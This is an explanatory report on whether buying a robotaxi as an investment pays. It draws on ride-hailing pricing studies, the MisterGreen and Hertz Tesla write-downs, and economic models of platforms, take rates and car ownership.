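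This looks much like the adjustment in the American cities, with passengers paying more and drivers waiting longer. Some British drivers blamed a recruitment drive, and one complained that having all of them on the road at once cost Uber nothing. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because demand and the number of drivers were changing too. The 258 drivers were also not a random sample of the 100,000 or so who work for Uber in Britain. They had signed up with a group that campaigns on these issues, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

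Worker Info Exchange separately estimated that Uber kept 20% of fares worldwide in 2021 and 30% in 2024, according to Morning Star's *Uber's dynamic pricing slashes driver wages, study finds*. That change is much bigger than the one in the British trip records, and it may partly reflect bookkeeping. In 2022, Uber changed its British arrangements so that passengers pay the company rather than the driver. Such a change can alter what a company counts as its own revenue without altering how it splits a fare.

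### Who gains from surge pricing

Surge pricing is the surcharge that Uber adds when passengers want more rides than the available drivers can provide. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to model passengers, drivers and how the app matches them, and compared surge pricing with a system in which Uber sets one overall price level. For every $100 of fares, surge pricing made passengers better off by $3.57 and drivers worse off by 98 cents, and it lowered Uber's current profits by 50 cents.

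Those figures come from the version that *Econometrica* published in September 2025. An earlier draft, based on Houston alone, had larger effects in the same directions. The draft's figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019), were a gain of $6.52 for riders and losses of $1.63 for drivers and $1.18 for Uber.

Drivers who worked long hours lost the most in Castillo's model. Someone who buys a robotaxi as an investment would resemble them, because they would want to keep the car on the road for as many hours as possible and so would sell many rides at quiet times. Someone who lends out a family car only on busy evenings would be more like a part-time driver. Evidence from China also suggests that the two kinds of owner would fare differently. Tang's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* reports that surge pricing cut full-time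 drivers' weekly earnings by 7.8%, while part-timers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more.

*Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services*, which uses data from the largest ride platform in China, estimates that surge pricing benefits drivers as well as customers and the platform, though it can do harm outside peak hours. The study that found drivers lose as a group covers a different country and company, so both may be right. In both studies, the hours when a car works seem to matter more to its owner than whether drivers as a group gain or lose.

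### A fixed fee or a commission

A platform can charge drivers for access by taking a share of each fare or a fixed fee in advance. City taxi drivers have long paid a fixed fee. In Boston, a driver needed a medallion, which is a permit to operate a taxi, and most drivers leased one. Before Uber arrived, a lease cost about $700 a week, often including the car, and the driver kept all the fares.

In *Uber versus Taxi* (2021), Angrist, Caldwell and Hall tested whether Uber drivers would rather pay a commission or a fixed weekly fee. In 2016 they picked 1,600 Boston drivers who worked between 5 and 25 hours a week, and offered each of them one week without commission, free of charge. About two thirds accepted. The rest did not, probably because many drivers ignored Uber's frequent messages. The researchers then offered a random selection of the drivers who had accepted the chance to buy further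 weeks with a lower commission or none, at prices from $15 to $165 a week.

The point at which such a lease pays off is easy to calculate:

weekly fares needed to break even = price of the lease ÷ reduction in the commission rate

A $110 lease that replaces a 25% commission saves the driver money only if fares exceed $440. The table shows what a driver would keep under each system, before fuel and other costs.

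| Fares in the week | With a 25% commission | With a $110 lease |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | −$110 |
| $300 | $225 | $190 |
| $440 | $330 | $330 |
| $600 | $450 | $490 |

The lease encourages work because the driver keeps all of every extra fare. In the weeks without commission, drivers who took part worked about 35% more hours and earned about 35% more in fares. Angrist and colleagues priced the leases so that about 60% of drivers should have found them attractive, but drivers bought only 45% of those on offer. Just over half of the drivers who refused a lease would have earned more with one. Among those who refused but still drove that week, the share was 87%, and they passed up an average of $115.

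Angrist and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. They estimate that drivers treated a $100 lease as if it cost about $140. With a 25% commission, the average active driver in Boston would have been willing to pay about $116 a week to avoid the commission, compared with about $160 if only the money mattered. This reluctance may have been sensible, since about one in ten drivers who bought a lease did not drive at all in the week it covered, perhaps because of illness or family trouble, and got no refund. In the American Economic Association's *What drives drivers?* (2021), Caldwell says that drivers value being able to work a few hours when it suits them without owing anything.

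A robotaxi owner cannot avoid fixed payments in this way. The car in the first section's example costs about $16,200 a year in subscription, insurance, registration, depreciation and forgone interest. The owner must earn about $310 a week to cover these costs, before buying any electricity. That is nearly three times the lease that many Boston drivers refused. A platform that charged only a commission would also earn less when the owner had a bad week. Tesla charges a fixed subscription, and may add a commission once it lets owners earn money from their cars.

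A fixed fee protects the owner of a busy car from the platform taking a larger cut of the best trips, but only until the fee is next due for renewal.

### Where drivers and robotaxi owners differ

Drivers sell mainly their time, and they lose little by stopping. Active Uber drivers in Boston averaged about 14 hours a week in the month before the experiment, and many drivers for such services have another job. When pay falls, they can go home or switch to Lyft, and they can still use their cars for shopping and commuting. Drivers who bought or leased a car specially for the work have more to lose, but in Boston only 8% had leased one through Uber's own programme.

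This freedom to stop is a large part of why earnings recovered after Uber cut fares. In the town with 1,000 driver hours, drivers would respond to a 10% fare cut by working about 950 hours, which would bring their earnings back to about $14.90 an hour, close to the original $15. Robotaxi owners have already paid for their cars, so they would keep them running as long as the payout covered the running costs. If no cars left, and passengers and surcharges responded in the same way, the payout per hour would settle at about $14.15, nearly 6% lower than before. For the owner in the first section's example, that fall would remove more than a quarter of the year's profit. The number of cars could take years to adjust, as owners stopped replacing the ones that wore out.

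The number of cars may also grow more slowly, so early owners might enjoy high fares for longer than the two months that drivers had. How much longer would depend mostly on the maker, which can see the same high fares and has a strong incentive to build more cars.

The biggest difference is how low competition can push earnings. The Boston drivers in the experiment made about $17.40 an hour after Uber's commission. The car cost roughly $4.60 an hour, based on the 30 cents a mile and the average speeds that Hall and colleagues report, and assuming that the driver had a passenger half the time. The remaining $12.80 paid for the driver's time. If pay had dropped far below that, many drivers would have left for something better, and their leaving would have pushed pay back up.

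A robotaxi owner hopes to keep that $12.80, minus the cost of software, cleaning and remote help. But a robotaxi doesn't take up a driver's time, so if anyone can add a car, competition could push the payout down until it covers only the cost of the car and an ordinary return. Drivers' hourly earnings held up as fares fell because drivers had other valuable uses for their time, but a Cybercab that may work only on Tesla's network has no such alternative.

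Medallion holders were the people in the taxi trade who most resembled investment owners. Boston had limited the number of medallions to 1,825, and investors and fleet owners bought them to lease to drivers. The limit kept the leases expensive and the medallions valuable. By the summer of 2016, almost 20,000 people were driving for Uber in the city without one. A medallion had cost more than $700,000 before ride-hailing, and Angrist and colleagues cite a report that the price then fell by about half.

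## MisterGreen and Hertz: fleets that lost money on resale value

A car bought for its income, like a Boston taxi medallion, loses value when people expect it to earn less. It can also lose value when the maker lowers the price of new ones. MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing firm, and Hertz, the American car-rental company, bought Teslas in large numbers shortly before Tesla cut its prices.

### What a used earning car is worth

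An investment owner will pay no more for a car than the present value of its future income:

value = income in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + income in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + … + income in year n ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly return the buyer could get on a similar investment, and n is the number of years the car has left. Income is what remains after commission, running costs and fees, but before depreciation. If the car will have scrap value, the buyer discounts that and adds it too.

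Suppose a car will earn $6,000 a year after expenses for five years and then be worthless. At a 10% discount rate, the first year's $6,000 is worth $5,455 today and the fifth year's is worth $3,726. All five years together are worth about $22,700. If the expected income halves, the car's value halves to about $11,400.

The price of a comparable new car also limits what a used one is worth. If the maker sells new cars for that same $22,700, a used one with four years left is worth about $19,000. If the maker then cuts the new price by a quarter, to about $17,100, a new car costs its buyer the equivalent of $4,500 a year over five years. Nobody will pay more per year for a used one, so the car with four years left is now worth at most $14,300. Its owner may still be clearing $6,000 a year, but other people can now enter the business and profit at anything above $4,500, and their competition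 will push earnings down towards that.

This second limit is weaker when new cars are hard to get, because some buyers will pay extra for a used car rather than wait for a new one.

### MisterGreen's fleet

MisterGreen bought electric cars, about 99% of them Teslas, and leased them out for a monthly fee that covered maintenance and insurance. When a lease ended, the company sold the car or leased it again. Its profit therefore depended on how accurately it guessed, at the start of each lease, what the car would be worth at the end.

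According to Electrek's *Tesla rental fleet that bought into Elon Musk’s self-driving lies goes bankrupt*, MisterGreen built its whole business model on Teslas holding their value and later earning money as robotaxis. Robotaxis seem to have been a smaller part of the plan at first, judging by the company's documents. In MisterGreen's *Financial Statements 2022*, the directors described Teslas as ready for self-driving, but they expected better resale values because of the cars' quality. The full robotaxi pitch appeared on the company's website around the time of Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024, when the fleet had already lost much of its value. MisterGreen advertised 5,000 Teslas "ready to be awakened into robotaxis" there, spoke of soon having 15,000, and invited Uber drivers to lease several each.

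MisterGreen paid for the cars almost entirely with borrowed money. Six lenders, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, lent up to 85% of the fleet's book value and held the cars as collateral. Private investors could buy bonds from €500. These bonds had no collateral and ranked behind the company's other creditors, according to their prospectus, *Basisprospectus* (2023). The table shows the company's position before and after Tesla's price cuts, according to its *Annual Report 2023*.

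| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases | 3,943 | 4,555 |
| Book value of leased cars | €180.9m | €130.7m |
| Loans from the six lenders | €137.7m | €147.2m |
| Bonds | €19.2m | €20.9m |
| Owners' equity | €14.5m | −€33.2m |

The prospectus estimated that a 5% fall in the value of the fleet would cost MisterGreen €8.2 million, so a fall of about 9% would have used up all its equity. Recent sales made such a fall look unlikely. In the first nine months of 2022, the company sold 102 used cars for an average of 11.7% more than their book value. The pandemic had disrupted car production, which probably kept used prices high.

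In 2023 Tesla repeatedly cut the price of new cars, and used prices fell too. MisterGreen wrote €41.3 million off its leased fleet, about 24% of its value and roughly €9,000 a car. It lost €47.6 million that year, after a profit of €1.9 million in 2022. Its business was still growing, with revenue up 7% and 612 more leases than a year earlier. Even without the write-down, it would have lost about €6.9 million before tax, partly because of higher interest rates, unpaid bills and repairs.

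MisterGreen tried to avoid selling returned cars at low prices by leasing them to new customers. This didn't solve the problem, because lower prices for new Teslas also reduced what customers would pay each month for used ones. The company had to set aside €2.3 million for used-car leases that it expected to cost more than they earned.

By the end of 2023, the leased cars and unsold stock together had a book value of €136.8 million, about €10 million less than MisterGreen owed the six lenders. Selling every car at that value would have left nothing for the bondholders. Private investors had bought €5.7 million of new bonds that year.

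The losses put the company in breach of its loan terms. Its main loan facility expired in February 2024, and the lenders then extended it by a month or two at a time. MisterGreen stopped paying interest on the bonds in December 2024 and stopped repaying them in May 2025. It did not sign its 2023 accounts until September 2025, and its auditor refused to give an opinion on them, according to a report by the Dutch broadcaster BNR cited in NL Times' *Tesla leasing firm in crisis after losing €41.3 million in value* (2025).

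In December 2025 the firm gave up looking for a buyer that would take on its debts and sold the cars instead. New Mobility News' *Tesla residual values sink Dutch single-brand leasing firm MisterGreen* (2025) reports that the Dutch and Belgian cars went to Rebel Lease, and that the banks also expected losses. Another leasing company, Van Mossel, bought the German fleet of about 600 Teslas (Van Mossel, 2025). Lambert later wrote that MisterGreen went bankrupt and that $40 million was lost, but New Mobility News describes a winding-down, and MisterGreen's *Important Announcement* to its Dutch customers mentions only a transfer of leases. The $40 million figure is well above the value of the bonds, so it could be right only if it includes some of the banks' losses.

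MisterGreen's founders, bondholders and banks bore the fall in the cars' value. Its customers kept their cars on the same terms, and Tesla had already been paid for them. The bondholders had a particularly poor bargain, because they would have received at most 8.5% a year even if the cars had become profitable robotaxis.

### Hertz's order and sell-off

Hertz announced in 2021 that it would buy 100,000 Teslas. In January 2024 it decided to sell 20,000 electric cars, a third of its American electric fleet, blaming weak demand and high repair costs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company would take a charge of about $245 million for the extra depreciation, or about $12,250 a car.

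Three months later, Hertz raised the number to 30,000 and took another charge of $195 million, which Tesla's price cuts had increased, Fortune reported in April 2024. Together, the two charges come to about $14,700 for each of the 30,000 cars, on top of the ordinary depreciation Hertz had already allowed for. Fortune reported in August 2024 that depreciation across Hertz's whole fleet, including petrol cars, reached $600 a month per car in the second quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier. At that rate, a car has to earn $7,200 a year after other costs to cover its loss of value.

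Hertz completed the sale by the end of 2024 and reported a net loss of $2.9 billion for that year, on revenue of $9.0 billion. Welch reports in *Hertz tumbles with worse-than-expected loss on EV sale plan* that the electric cars contributed to the loss. But Hertz took $245 million of the charges in 2023, so much of the 2024 loss probably had other causes. The effect of price cuts alone is harder to isolate at Hertz than at MisterGreen, because Hertz's customers also did not want the cars and repairs cost more than it had expected. Hertz survived because most of its business did not depend on Teslas.

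### Wear, age, obsolete hardware and price cuts

A car can lose value for several reasons, and an owner can do more about some of them than others. The table applies each reason to the car that would clear $6,000 a year for five years and is worth $22,700.

| Cause | Effect on the car's value | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage | Driving that uses up one year of its life reduces it to $19,000 | Accept only work that pays for the wear |
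| Age | A year in a garage also reduces it to $19,000 if the battery will last only five years | Use the car as much as possible while it lasts |
| Obsolete hardware | If it can't run the current driving software, it is worth only what it would fetch for other uses or as scrap | Pay for an upgrade, if the maker offers one |
| Cheaper new cars | A price cut of a quarter reduces it to $17,100 | Very little, unless the maker has agreed to buy it back |

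Mileage is the least troubling of these losses, because the owner gets fares in return. The others happen whether or not the car is earning. Obsolete hardware is a bigger danger for a robotaxi than for a family car, because the owner of a family car can still drive it when the software is out of date. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it would be nearly useless with outdated software. Bitcoin miners have the same problem when newer machines do the same work with less electricity.

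MisterGreen's accounts allow a rough comparison between expected and unexpected losses. Its planned depreciation, based on the length of each lease and the agreed mileage, covers age and wear. In 2023 this was €25.7 million, or about €6,000 a car. MisterGreen also took a write-down of €41.3 million, mostly because new Teslas had become cheaper and the market for used ones had weakened. The write-down included losses that MisterGreen expected by the end of each lease, so not all of it belonged to 2023. Even so, it equalled about nineteen months of planned depreciation.

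### Why a maker may undercut its earlier buyers

Ronald Coase, a British economist, explained in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) why the only seller of a long-lasting product may end up competing with the products it has already sold. Suppose a maker can build a car for $20,000. A thousand people will pay $40,000 for one, and another 500 will pay $30,000. Selling only to the first group brings the maker a profit of $20 million. It can then make another $5 million by cutting the price to $30,000 and selling to the second group. The price cut takes $10,000 off the value of each early buyer's car, but the maker doesn't bear that loss because it has already been paid.

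Early buyers who expect the price cut and don't mind waiting will refuse to pay $40,000. The maker then has to charge everyone $30,000 from the start and earns only $15 million. It would earn more if it could convince buyers that it would never cut the price. But after the first thousand sales it would profit from a cut, so buyers have little reason to believe it. Coase argued that if buyers are patient enough, even a monopolist may have to sell at the price that competition would produce.

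Tesla is not a monopolist, and Coase's argument doesn't fully explain its price cuts. MisterGreen's directors attributed the cuts to rising interest rates and the number of unsold cars. Other makers were also bringing out more electric models, and a maker facing competition lowers its prices when its costs fall. But Coase's argument does explain why earlier buyers' losses do little to deter a maker from cutting prices to sell more.

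Coase also described ways for a seller to restrain itself. One way is to lease the product instead of selling it, so that the seller bears any fall in value. Tesla bears that loss on the Cybercabs it keeps for its own fleet, but not on those it sells. Another is to promise to buy the product back at a fixed price. MisterGreen had such a guarantee from Tesla for about a quarter of its cars in late 2022, and bore the resale risk on the rest.

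Large customers demanded more protection after the 2023 price cuts. By February 2024, according to Fortune, all makers of electric cars were offering buy-back guarantees to leasing companies. The head of Ayvens, a global leasing firm, said carmakers had already sent it cheques for its losses. Fortune reported in May 2024 that rental executives and fleet managers described Tesla's response as steep unofficial discounts on cars it had in stock. Such discounts help only customers who buy more Teslas, and if they lower the market price, they reduce the value of the Teslas those customers already own.

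Customers can also punish a maker by leaving. The software company SAP stopped offering Teslas to its employees because changing prices made planning difficult, and Sixt, Europe's biggest rental company, dropped them too. Someone who buys one or two robotaxis can't threaten Tesla with the loss of a large order, and seems much less likely to get a cheque.

### The "appreciating asset" claim

In 2019 Musk told buyers that a Tesla was "an appreciating asset – not a depreciating asset", because software would turn it into a robotaxi. He suggested that a Model 3 could be worth $100,000 to $200,000. That year he also promised gross profit of $30,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth about $114,000 over five years and $184,000 over ten, which is consistent with his estimate of the car's value.

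The calculation leaves out the price of a new car. In 2024 MisterGreen's website listed a new Model 3 from about €42,000. As long as Tesla sold new ones at that price, nobody would pay $100,000 for a used one with the same abilities. For the claim to come true, Tesla would have to raise the price of new cars, stop selling them or be unable to build enough.

A car that earns money also loses value because it has one less year of income left each year. The $22,700 car has four years left after its first year. It would still be worth $22,700 only if buyers expected about $7,200 a year from it instead of $6,000, a fifth more. A year later, with three years left, they would have to expect about $9,100. A new car would also have to cost at least $27,200 after the first year, or buyers would choose that instead.

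A sudden improvement in software could still give early buyers a large one-off gain by making their cars worth more than they paid. For that to happen, the existing cars would need good enough hardware, regulators would have to allow them to carry passengers, and Tesla would have to let owners keep a reasonable share of the fares. The gain would last only while robotaxis were scarce.

So far resale prices have fallen instead. At the end of 2023, MisterGreen valued its unsold cars at €6.1 million, or 40% of the €15.4 million it had paid for them. In September 2026 Lambert wrote that used Teslas had lost value about three times as fast as the overall used-car market.

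These were the prices of cars that still needed a driver, and Musk could fairly answer that his claim was about cars that did not. But he was making a prediction about cars on sale in 2019, and their owners still cannot use them as robotaxis. If Tesla does allow it, the Cybercab will limit what those cars are worth for taxi work. A buyer who can get a new robotaxi for $29,990, and is allowed to earn money with it, has little reason to pay more for an old Model 3 unless the extra seats bring in higher fares.

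## Economic models of a city with privately owned robotaxis

A robotaxi's earnings depend on how many other people buy one. No city has enough privately owned robotaxis to measure this yet, so the evidence comes from economic models. In the most detailed model, which Li and Zardini published in November 2026, people decide whether to buy a car, knowing what it could earn. Most earlier models take the number of private cars as given.

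### How people choose to buy, list or hire

The model describes a city whose residents differ only in how long they travel each day. Each can own at most one self-driving car. Owners can list their car on a platform when they don't need it. Residents without a car try to hire a listed one. The platform offers them the nearest idle car within 2 km, and they accept if the pick-up is quick enough. Otherwise they use other transport.

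These choices affect one another. When more owners list their cars, more cars stand idle at any moment, so riders wait less and fewer people need a car of their own. But the listed cars also share the same riders, so each one earns less. Owners also worry that their car may be out with a passenger when they recall it. A busier car earns more but is more likely to fail a recall, which Li and Zardini define as being unable to finish its current job within five minutes.

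The owner's payoff is:

payoff = x + s × u × (a − b × x) − c

- x is the share of the day that the owner spends travelling, which also measures what that travel is worth
- s is the share of the day for which the owner lists the car
- u is paid utilisation, the share of listed time with a passenger on board
- a is the owner's net income per unit of paid time, which is the payout minus running costs, including those of driving to the pick-up
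- b is the cost of failed recalls per unit of paid time, for someone who travels all day
- c is the cost of having the car, including its price spread over its life, maintenance and insurance.

The model measures money as a fraction of the value of a whole day's travel in one's own car. The amount listed, s, multiplies everything in the brackets, so an owner lists either all of the car's spare time or none of it. Owners list their cars if a is larger than b × x, so people who travel a lot don't list theirs.

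A resident without a car gets x × R, where R is the average value of an hour's travel minus the fare, the wait and the inconvenience of using someone else's car. A resident buys a car if the owner's payoff is higher.

An investment owner hardly travels, so x is close to zero and s is close to one. The payoff shrinks to u × a − c, and the condition for buying is:

u × a > c

In words, a listed car's daily or yearly income must cover its cost. Nobody can check this for one car alone, because u depends on how many other people have bought and listed cars, and those people are making the same calculation.

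### Who owns the cars in one example city

Li and Zardini base the model's numbers on American data. Residents travel for an average of 58.6 minutes a day, within a 12-hour window, and a ride lasts 20 minutes. The fare of $18.75 an hour, the 25% take rate, the running cost of $6 an hour and the car's daily cost of $31.72 are the same as in the first section. Self-driving equipment adds a further cost, which varies between runs of the model. An hour of travel in one's own car is worth $37.50.

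In one modelled market, there are 20 potential participants per square kilometre and the equipment adds $10 a day. Without a platform, a car costs $41.72 a day and is worth $37.50 for each hour its owner travels, so only the 34.4% of residents who travel for more than 67 minutes a day buy one.

The platform changes this by making it easier to live without a car. Riders pay the $18.75 fare and lose about $2.10 to waiting and $1.90 to inconvenience, which leaves them about $14.80 of the $37.50. Owning a car now adds only about $22.70 an hour, so a resident has to travel 110 minutes a day to justify owning one. The table shows how the residents divide. The percentages are Li and Zardini's, and the travel times follow from their equations.

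| Daily travel | Share of residents | Without the platform | With the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 19 minutes | 12.4% | No car | Buy a car and list it |
| 19 to 67 minutes | 53.2% | No car | Hire |
| 67 to 110 minutes | 24.0% | Own a car | Give it up and hire |
| Over 110 minutes | 10.4% | Own a car | Own a car and don't list it |

In the model, car ownership falls from 34.4% of residents to 22.9%, even though one resident in eight has bought a car only to rent it out. These investors supply the whole shared fleet. The people who travel most don't list their cars because calling a car back would fail about 39% of the time.

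Whether a market forms depends on when people travel. If everyone travels within the same four hours, Li and Zardini find no market at any density or equipment cost they tried. Even a car that carried passengers for all four hours and never drove to a pick-up would earn an investment owner only $32.25 after commission and running costs, barely more than the $31.72 cost of an ordinary car. People who own a car for themselves can't supply the rides either, because they are using it in those hours. With an eight-hour window, a market forms only in dense cities with cheap equipment. Real cities have trips throughout the day, but also rush hours, when a fleet earns much of its money.

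A market that could sustain itself can also fail to start. If no owners list their cars, riders have none to hire, and without riders, owners have no reason to list. A platform can avoid this by putting its own cars on the road first, as Tesla has done.

### How the owner, the platform and the riders divide the money

The next table gives an investment owner's average day in the same city, calculated from the model's equations. This owner never travels, so recalls don't matter. The first column of figures uses the 25% take rate. The second uses about 32%, which Li and Zardini find maximizes the platform's earnings if it keeps the fare at $18.75.

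| | 25% take rate | About 32% take rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a passenger | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Fares | $108.40 | $142.00 |
| Platform's commission | −$27.10 | −$45.80 |
| Running costs | −$37.10 | −$50.00 |
| Cost of the car and equipment | −$41.70 | −$41.70 |
| **Owner's profit** | **$2.50** | **$4.50** |

At the lower take rate, the owner makes a profit of about $900 a year and the platform collects about $9,900 from the same car. This owner does better than any other investor in the city. Someone who travels 19 minutes a day loses enough through failed recalls that buying the car is no better for them than hiring one.

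Even the $2.50 depends on two restrictions in the model. Nobody can own more than one car, and owners can't hire another car while their own is out with a passenger. If companies could buy hundreds of cars each, free entry would push the profit towards zero.

The owner in the table makes more when the platform takes a larger share. The higher take rate cuts the payout for each hour with a passenger from $14.06 to about $12.70, so some investors give up their cars. The share of residents who own a car as an investment falls from 12.4% to about 9%, and each remaining car is busier. Busier cars are also less likely to be available when their owners call them back. This deters people who travel a little from owning one, which leaves less competition for owners who don't travel at all.

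But both cities in this comparison have fully adjusted. If the rate rose from 25% to 32% after an owner bought a car, the owner would at first have the same 5.8 paid hours at a lower payout, and the $2.50 profit would become a loss of about $5.40 a day. The loss would last until about a quarter of the investors' cars were gone, which could take years because the payout would still cover the running costs.

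The platform can change its revenue by adjusting the fare or the take rate. Li and Zardini tried fares from $0.50 to $35 an hour with take rates from 0% to 95%, and recorded the platform's revenue and the change in car ownership for each combination. They then identified the revenue frontier, the combinations at which the platform could earn more only if car ownership were higher.

Along that frontier, the payout to owners hardly changes. In the city with $10 equipment, it stays at about $12.70 an hour whatever the fare. At a fare of $18.75, the platform keeps $6.05 of each hour's fare. If it raised the fare to $25 and still paid owners $12.70, it would keep $12.30, a take rate of 49%. Riders would pay the extra $6.25, and all of it would go to the platform.

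The payout stays the same because its only function is to keep just enough cars on the road. If the platform raises the payout, more people buy cars, and those cars sit idle for much of the day. With a take rate of zero, owners receive the full $18.75, but so many cars are idle that each still earns little. The study of Uber's fare changes found that drivers' earnings returned to their old level in much the same way.

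Paying less affects the market much more suddenly. By the model's equations, a payout of about $12.20 would leave 11% of travel by people without cars unserved and reduce the platform's revenue. Below about $11.80, owners could not cover the cost of their cars and the market would disappear. A platform that knew these numbers would therefore pay its owners neither generously nor very badly. A real platform doesn't know them, so it would probably pay somewhat more to allow for error, and owners could keep the difference.

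Riders do well in the model, but Li and Zardini exaggerate riders' gains by assuming that the alternative to hiring a robotaxi is worth nothing. In a city with good buses and trains, the platform could not raise its fare as much before riders left. The model also leaves out the cost of running the network, so the platform's share is revenue rather than profit.

### What happens to investors when robotaxis get cheaper

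In the model, people who own robotaxis as an investment tend to lose when self-driving equipment gets cheaper, because more people then have cars for their own use, which leaves fewer riders and more spare cars.

If the equipment adds nothing to the cost of a car in the city above, cars with paid work carry passengers for 23.5% of their listed time, or about 2.8 hours in a 12-hour day. An investment owner would earn about $22 a day after commission and running costs, but the car costs $31.72 a day, leaving a loss of roughly $10. If the equipment cost $10 a day, the same owner would make a profit of $2.50 a day. Someone who bought at that higher price before the equipment became free would lose even more than the investment owner who bought afterward.

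Better technology for returning cars to their owners has a similar effect. If the platform can learn people's schedules and have the car home in time, more people who own a car for themselves will list it, while investors have little use for the feature. In a dense city where equipment costs $30 a day, investors supply the whole fleet if the platform prevents no failed recalls (cars not getting home in time), but none of it once the platform can prevent about 46% of them.

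Both changes would help a maker such as Tesla sell cars to families, so investors would earn their best returns while the cars were still expensive and inconvenient to share.

### Subsidies and taxes

If a city subsidises rides to make robotaxis affordable, riders in the model pay less, while the platform and the owner still receive their shares of the full fare. The owner earns no more per paid hour but gets more paid hours. In the city with $10 equipment and a 25% take rate, one more paid hour a day is worth about $7.65 to an owner after running costs and $4.69 to the platform.

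Li and Zardini modeled subsidies in a dense city where self-driving equipment cost nothing extra. Car ownership fell at first, as people switched to hiring cars. Listed cars became busier, and eventually their income covered the full cost of a car. At that point, about 16% of residents became investment owners all at once, and ownership jumped again. Part of the public money had created a business for investors. They probably kept little of it as profit because so many entered, and much of it would have gone to whoever sold them the cars.

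Investors cannot pass on a tax. In the dense city with $30 equipment, an investor who never travels makes about $6.70 a day, and the market ends if each car is taxed about $6 a day or if owners are barred from listing their cars for about an hour and a half of the 12 hours. Ordinary owners in that city cannot replace the investors' cars by listing their own when they aren't using them, because people who travel a lot are unwilling to list theirs.

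### Models in which nobody buys or sells a car

Economists had already studied people who rent out their own goods, such as tools or holiday homes. Li and Zardini credit Benjaafar and colleagues (2019) with showing that a rental market can raise or lower the number of owners, depending on the cost of owning, the rental price and the share of that price the owner keeps. Filippas, Horton and Zeckhauser (2020) distinguished the short run, when ownership is fixed, from the long run, when people can buy or sell goods in response to the rental market.

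Most models of private robotaxis cover only the short run. Wang, Lin and Li (2021), in *Aggregate Modeling and Equilibrium Analysis of the Crowdsourcing Market for Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that a fixed number of people already own self-driving cars. An owner rents the car to the platform if the payment per ride times the expected number of rides exceeds the extra cost of energy, wear and worry. The platform keeps the difference between the fares and these payments. In their examples, the platform is very profitable except when few cars take part.

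That profit comes partly from assuming that owners have already paid for their cars. As the first section showed, such owners accept much lower fares than investors need. A platform could take advantage of this as long as enough people wanted cars for their own use, but nobody would buy a car for the income.

*Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) extends a model of this kind to vary by time and location, and applies it to Chicago. The platform owns some cars and rents others by the hour, at a price that varies by area. Each private owner has a minimum price for renting out their car. Renting private cars reduces the platform's costs most when owners and riders need cars at different times.

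Owners can gain in this model because the platform pays everyone in the same area and hour the same price. If the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly between $4 and $10 an hour, and the platform pays $7, half of them rent out their cars and gain an average of $1.50 an hour. A platform that could estimate each owner's minimum could keep some of that gain by paying owners different prices, much as Uber now calculates drivers' pay trip by trip.

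To see how much the short-run assumption matters, Li and Zardini ran the model with car ownership fixed at the level it would have without a platform. In the city where equipment cost nothing extra, 37% of residents listed their cars, and each car was busy 6.1% of the time. When people could buy and sell cars, 17.1% listed them, and each car was busy 23.5% of the time. In the dense city with $30 equipment, there was no market when ownership was fixed, because the investors who would have supplied the cars could not buy them.

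### A platform with its own cars

Li and Zardini assume a single platform that owns no cars, so the most important question their model leaves out is how a platform such as Tesla divides trips between its own cars and other people's.

*The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that owns self-driving cars and also uses human drivers. As in the earlier Tesla example, the platform earns more from a trip when it sends its own car. Gao and colleagues prove that under the platform's most profitable plan, human drivers serve riders only if the platform's own cars are fully used, so drivers get the remaining trips.

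The platform can sometimes earn more by leaving convenient trips to human drivers and sending its own cars to the places they avoid, because drivers like to wait in profitable areas and don't like driving empty to distant ones. The platform would have less reason to leave convenient trips to private robotaxis if their owners had to let it decide where the cars went. Those owners would have the same priority for trips as human drivers but would be unable to refuse a bad one.

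### Competition between platforms

A platform with a rival can't simply raise the fare and keep the difference. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) models two platforms that compete for riders and drivers and then gain access to self-driving cars. It compares a market where the platforms own those cars with one where individuals do.

Access to self-driving cars reduces platforms' profits when the cars are expensive and the platforms own them, or when the cars are cheap and individuals own them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains that a platform with its own cars has to commit money before it knows how many riders it will have, while one that uses other people's cars can bring them in as needed. If those cars are cheap, competing platforms can easily start a price war.

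A platform has more reason to cut fares when it pays car owners less. Suppose it sells 100 passenger hours at $18.75 each and pays owners $12.70 per hour. If it cuts the fare by a dollar, it loses $100 on its existing riders and makes $5.05 on each hour it wins from its rival, so it needs to win about 20 hours to come out ahead. If cheaper cars reduce the payout to $8, it makes $9.75 on each new hour and needs to win only about 10. Its rival has the same incentive, so both platforms can end up with lower fares and no more riders than before.

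In this example, the payout to car owners has fallen too, so the money that the platforms lose goes to riders. Owners would gain from competition if the platforms had to bid against each other for a limited number of cars, but only until more cars arrived. The cars would also have to be able to switch platforms, which Tesla's contract does not allow.

Siddiq and Taylor find that private ownership always raises total welfare compared with having no self-driving cars, while platform ownership lowers it if the cars are expensive. This is a good argument for letting private cars onto a network, but it gives an individual little reason to buy one. When the cars are cheap, total welfare rises because riders gain more than the platforms lose. When the cars are expensive, riders and drivers together are worse off whoever owns the cars, because fares don't fall enough to make up for the drop in drivers'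 pay.

### Who supplies the cars

Fares also depend on whether one company or many supply the robotaxis. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) compares a single supplier with competing ones. In each case, the robotaxis either share an app with human drivers or have a separate one. Robotaxis have lower operating costs than human drivers in the model, but fares do not always fall.

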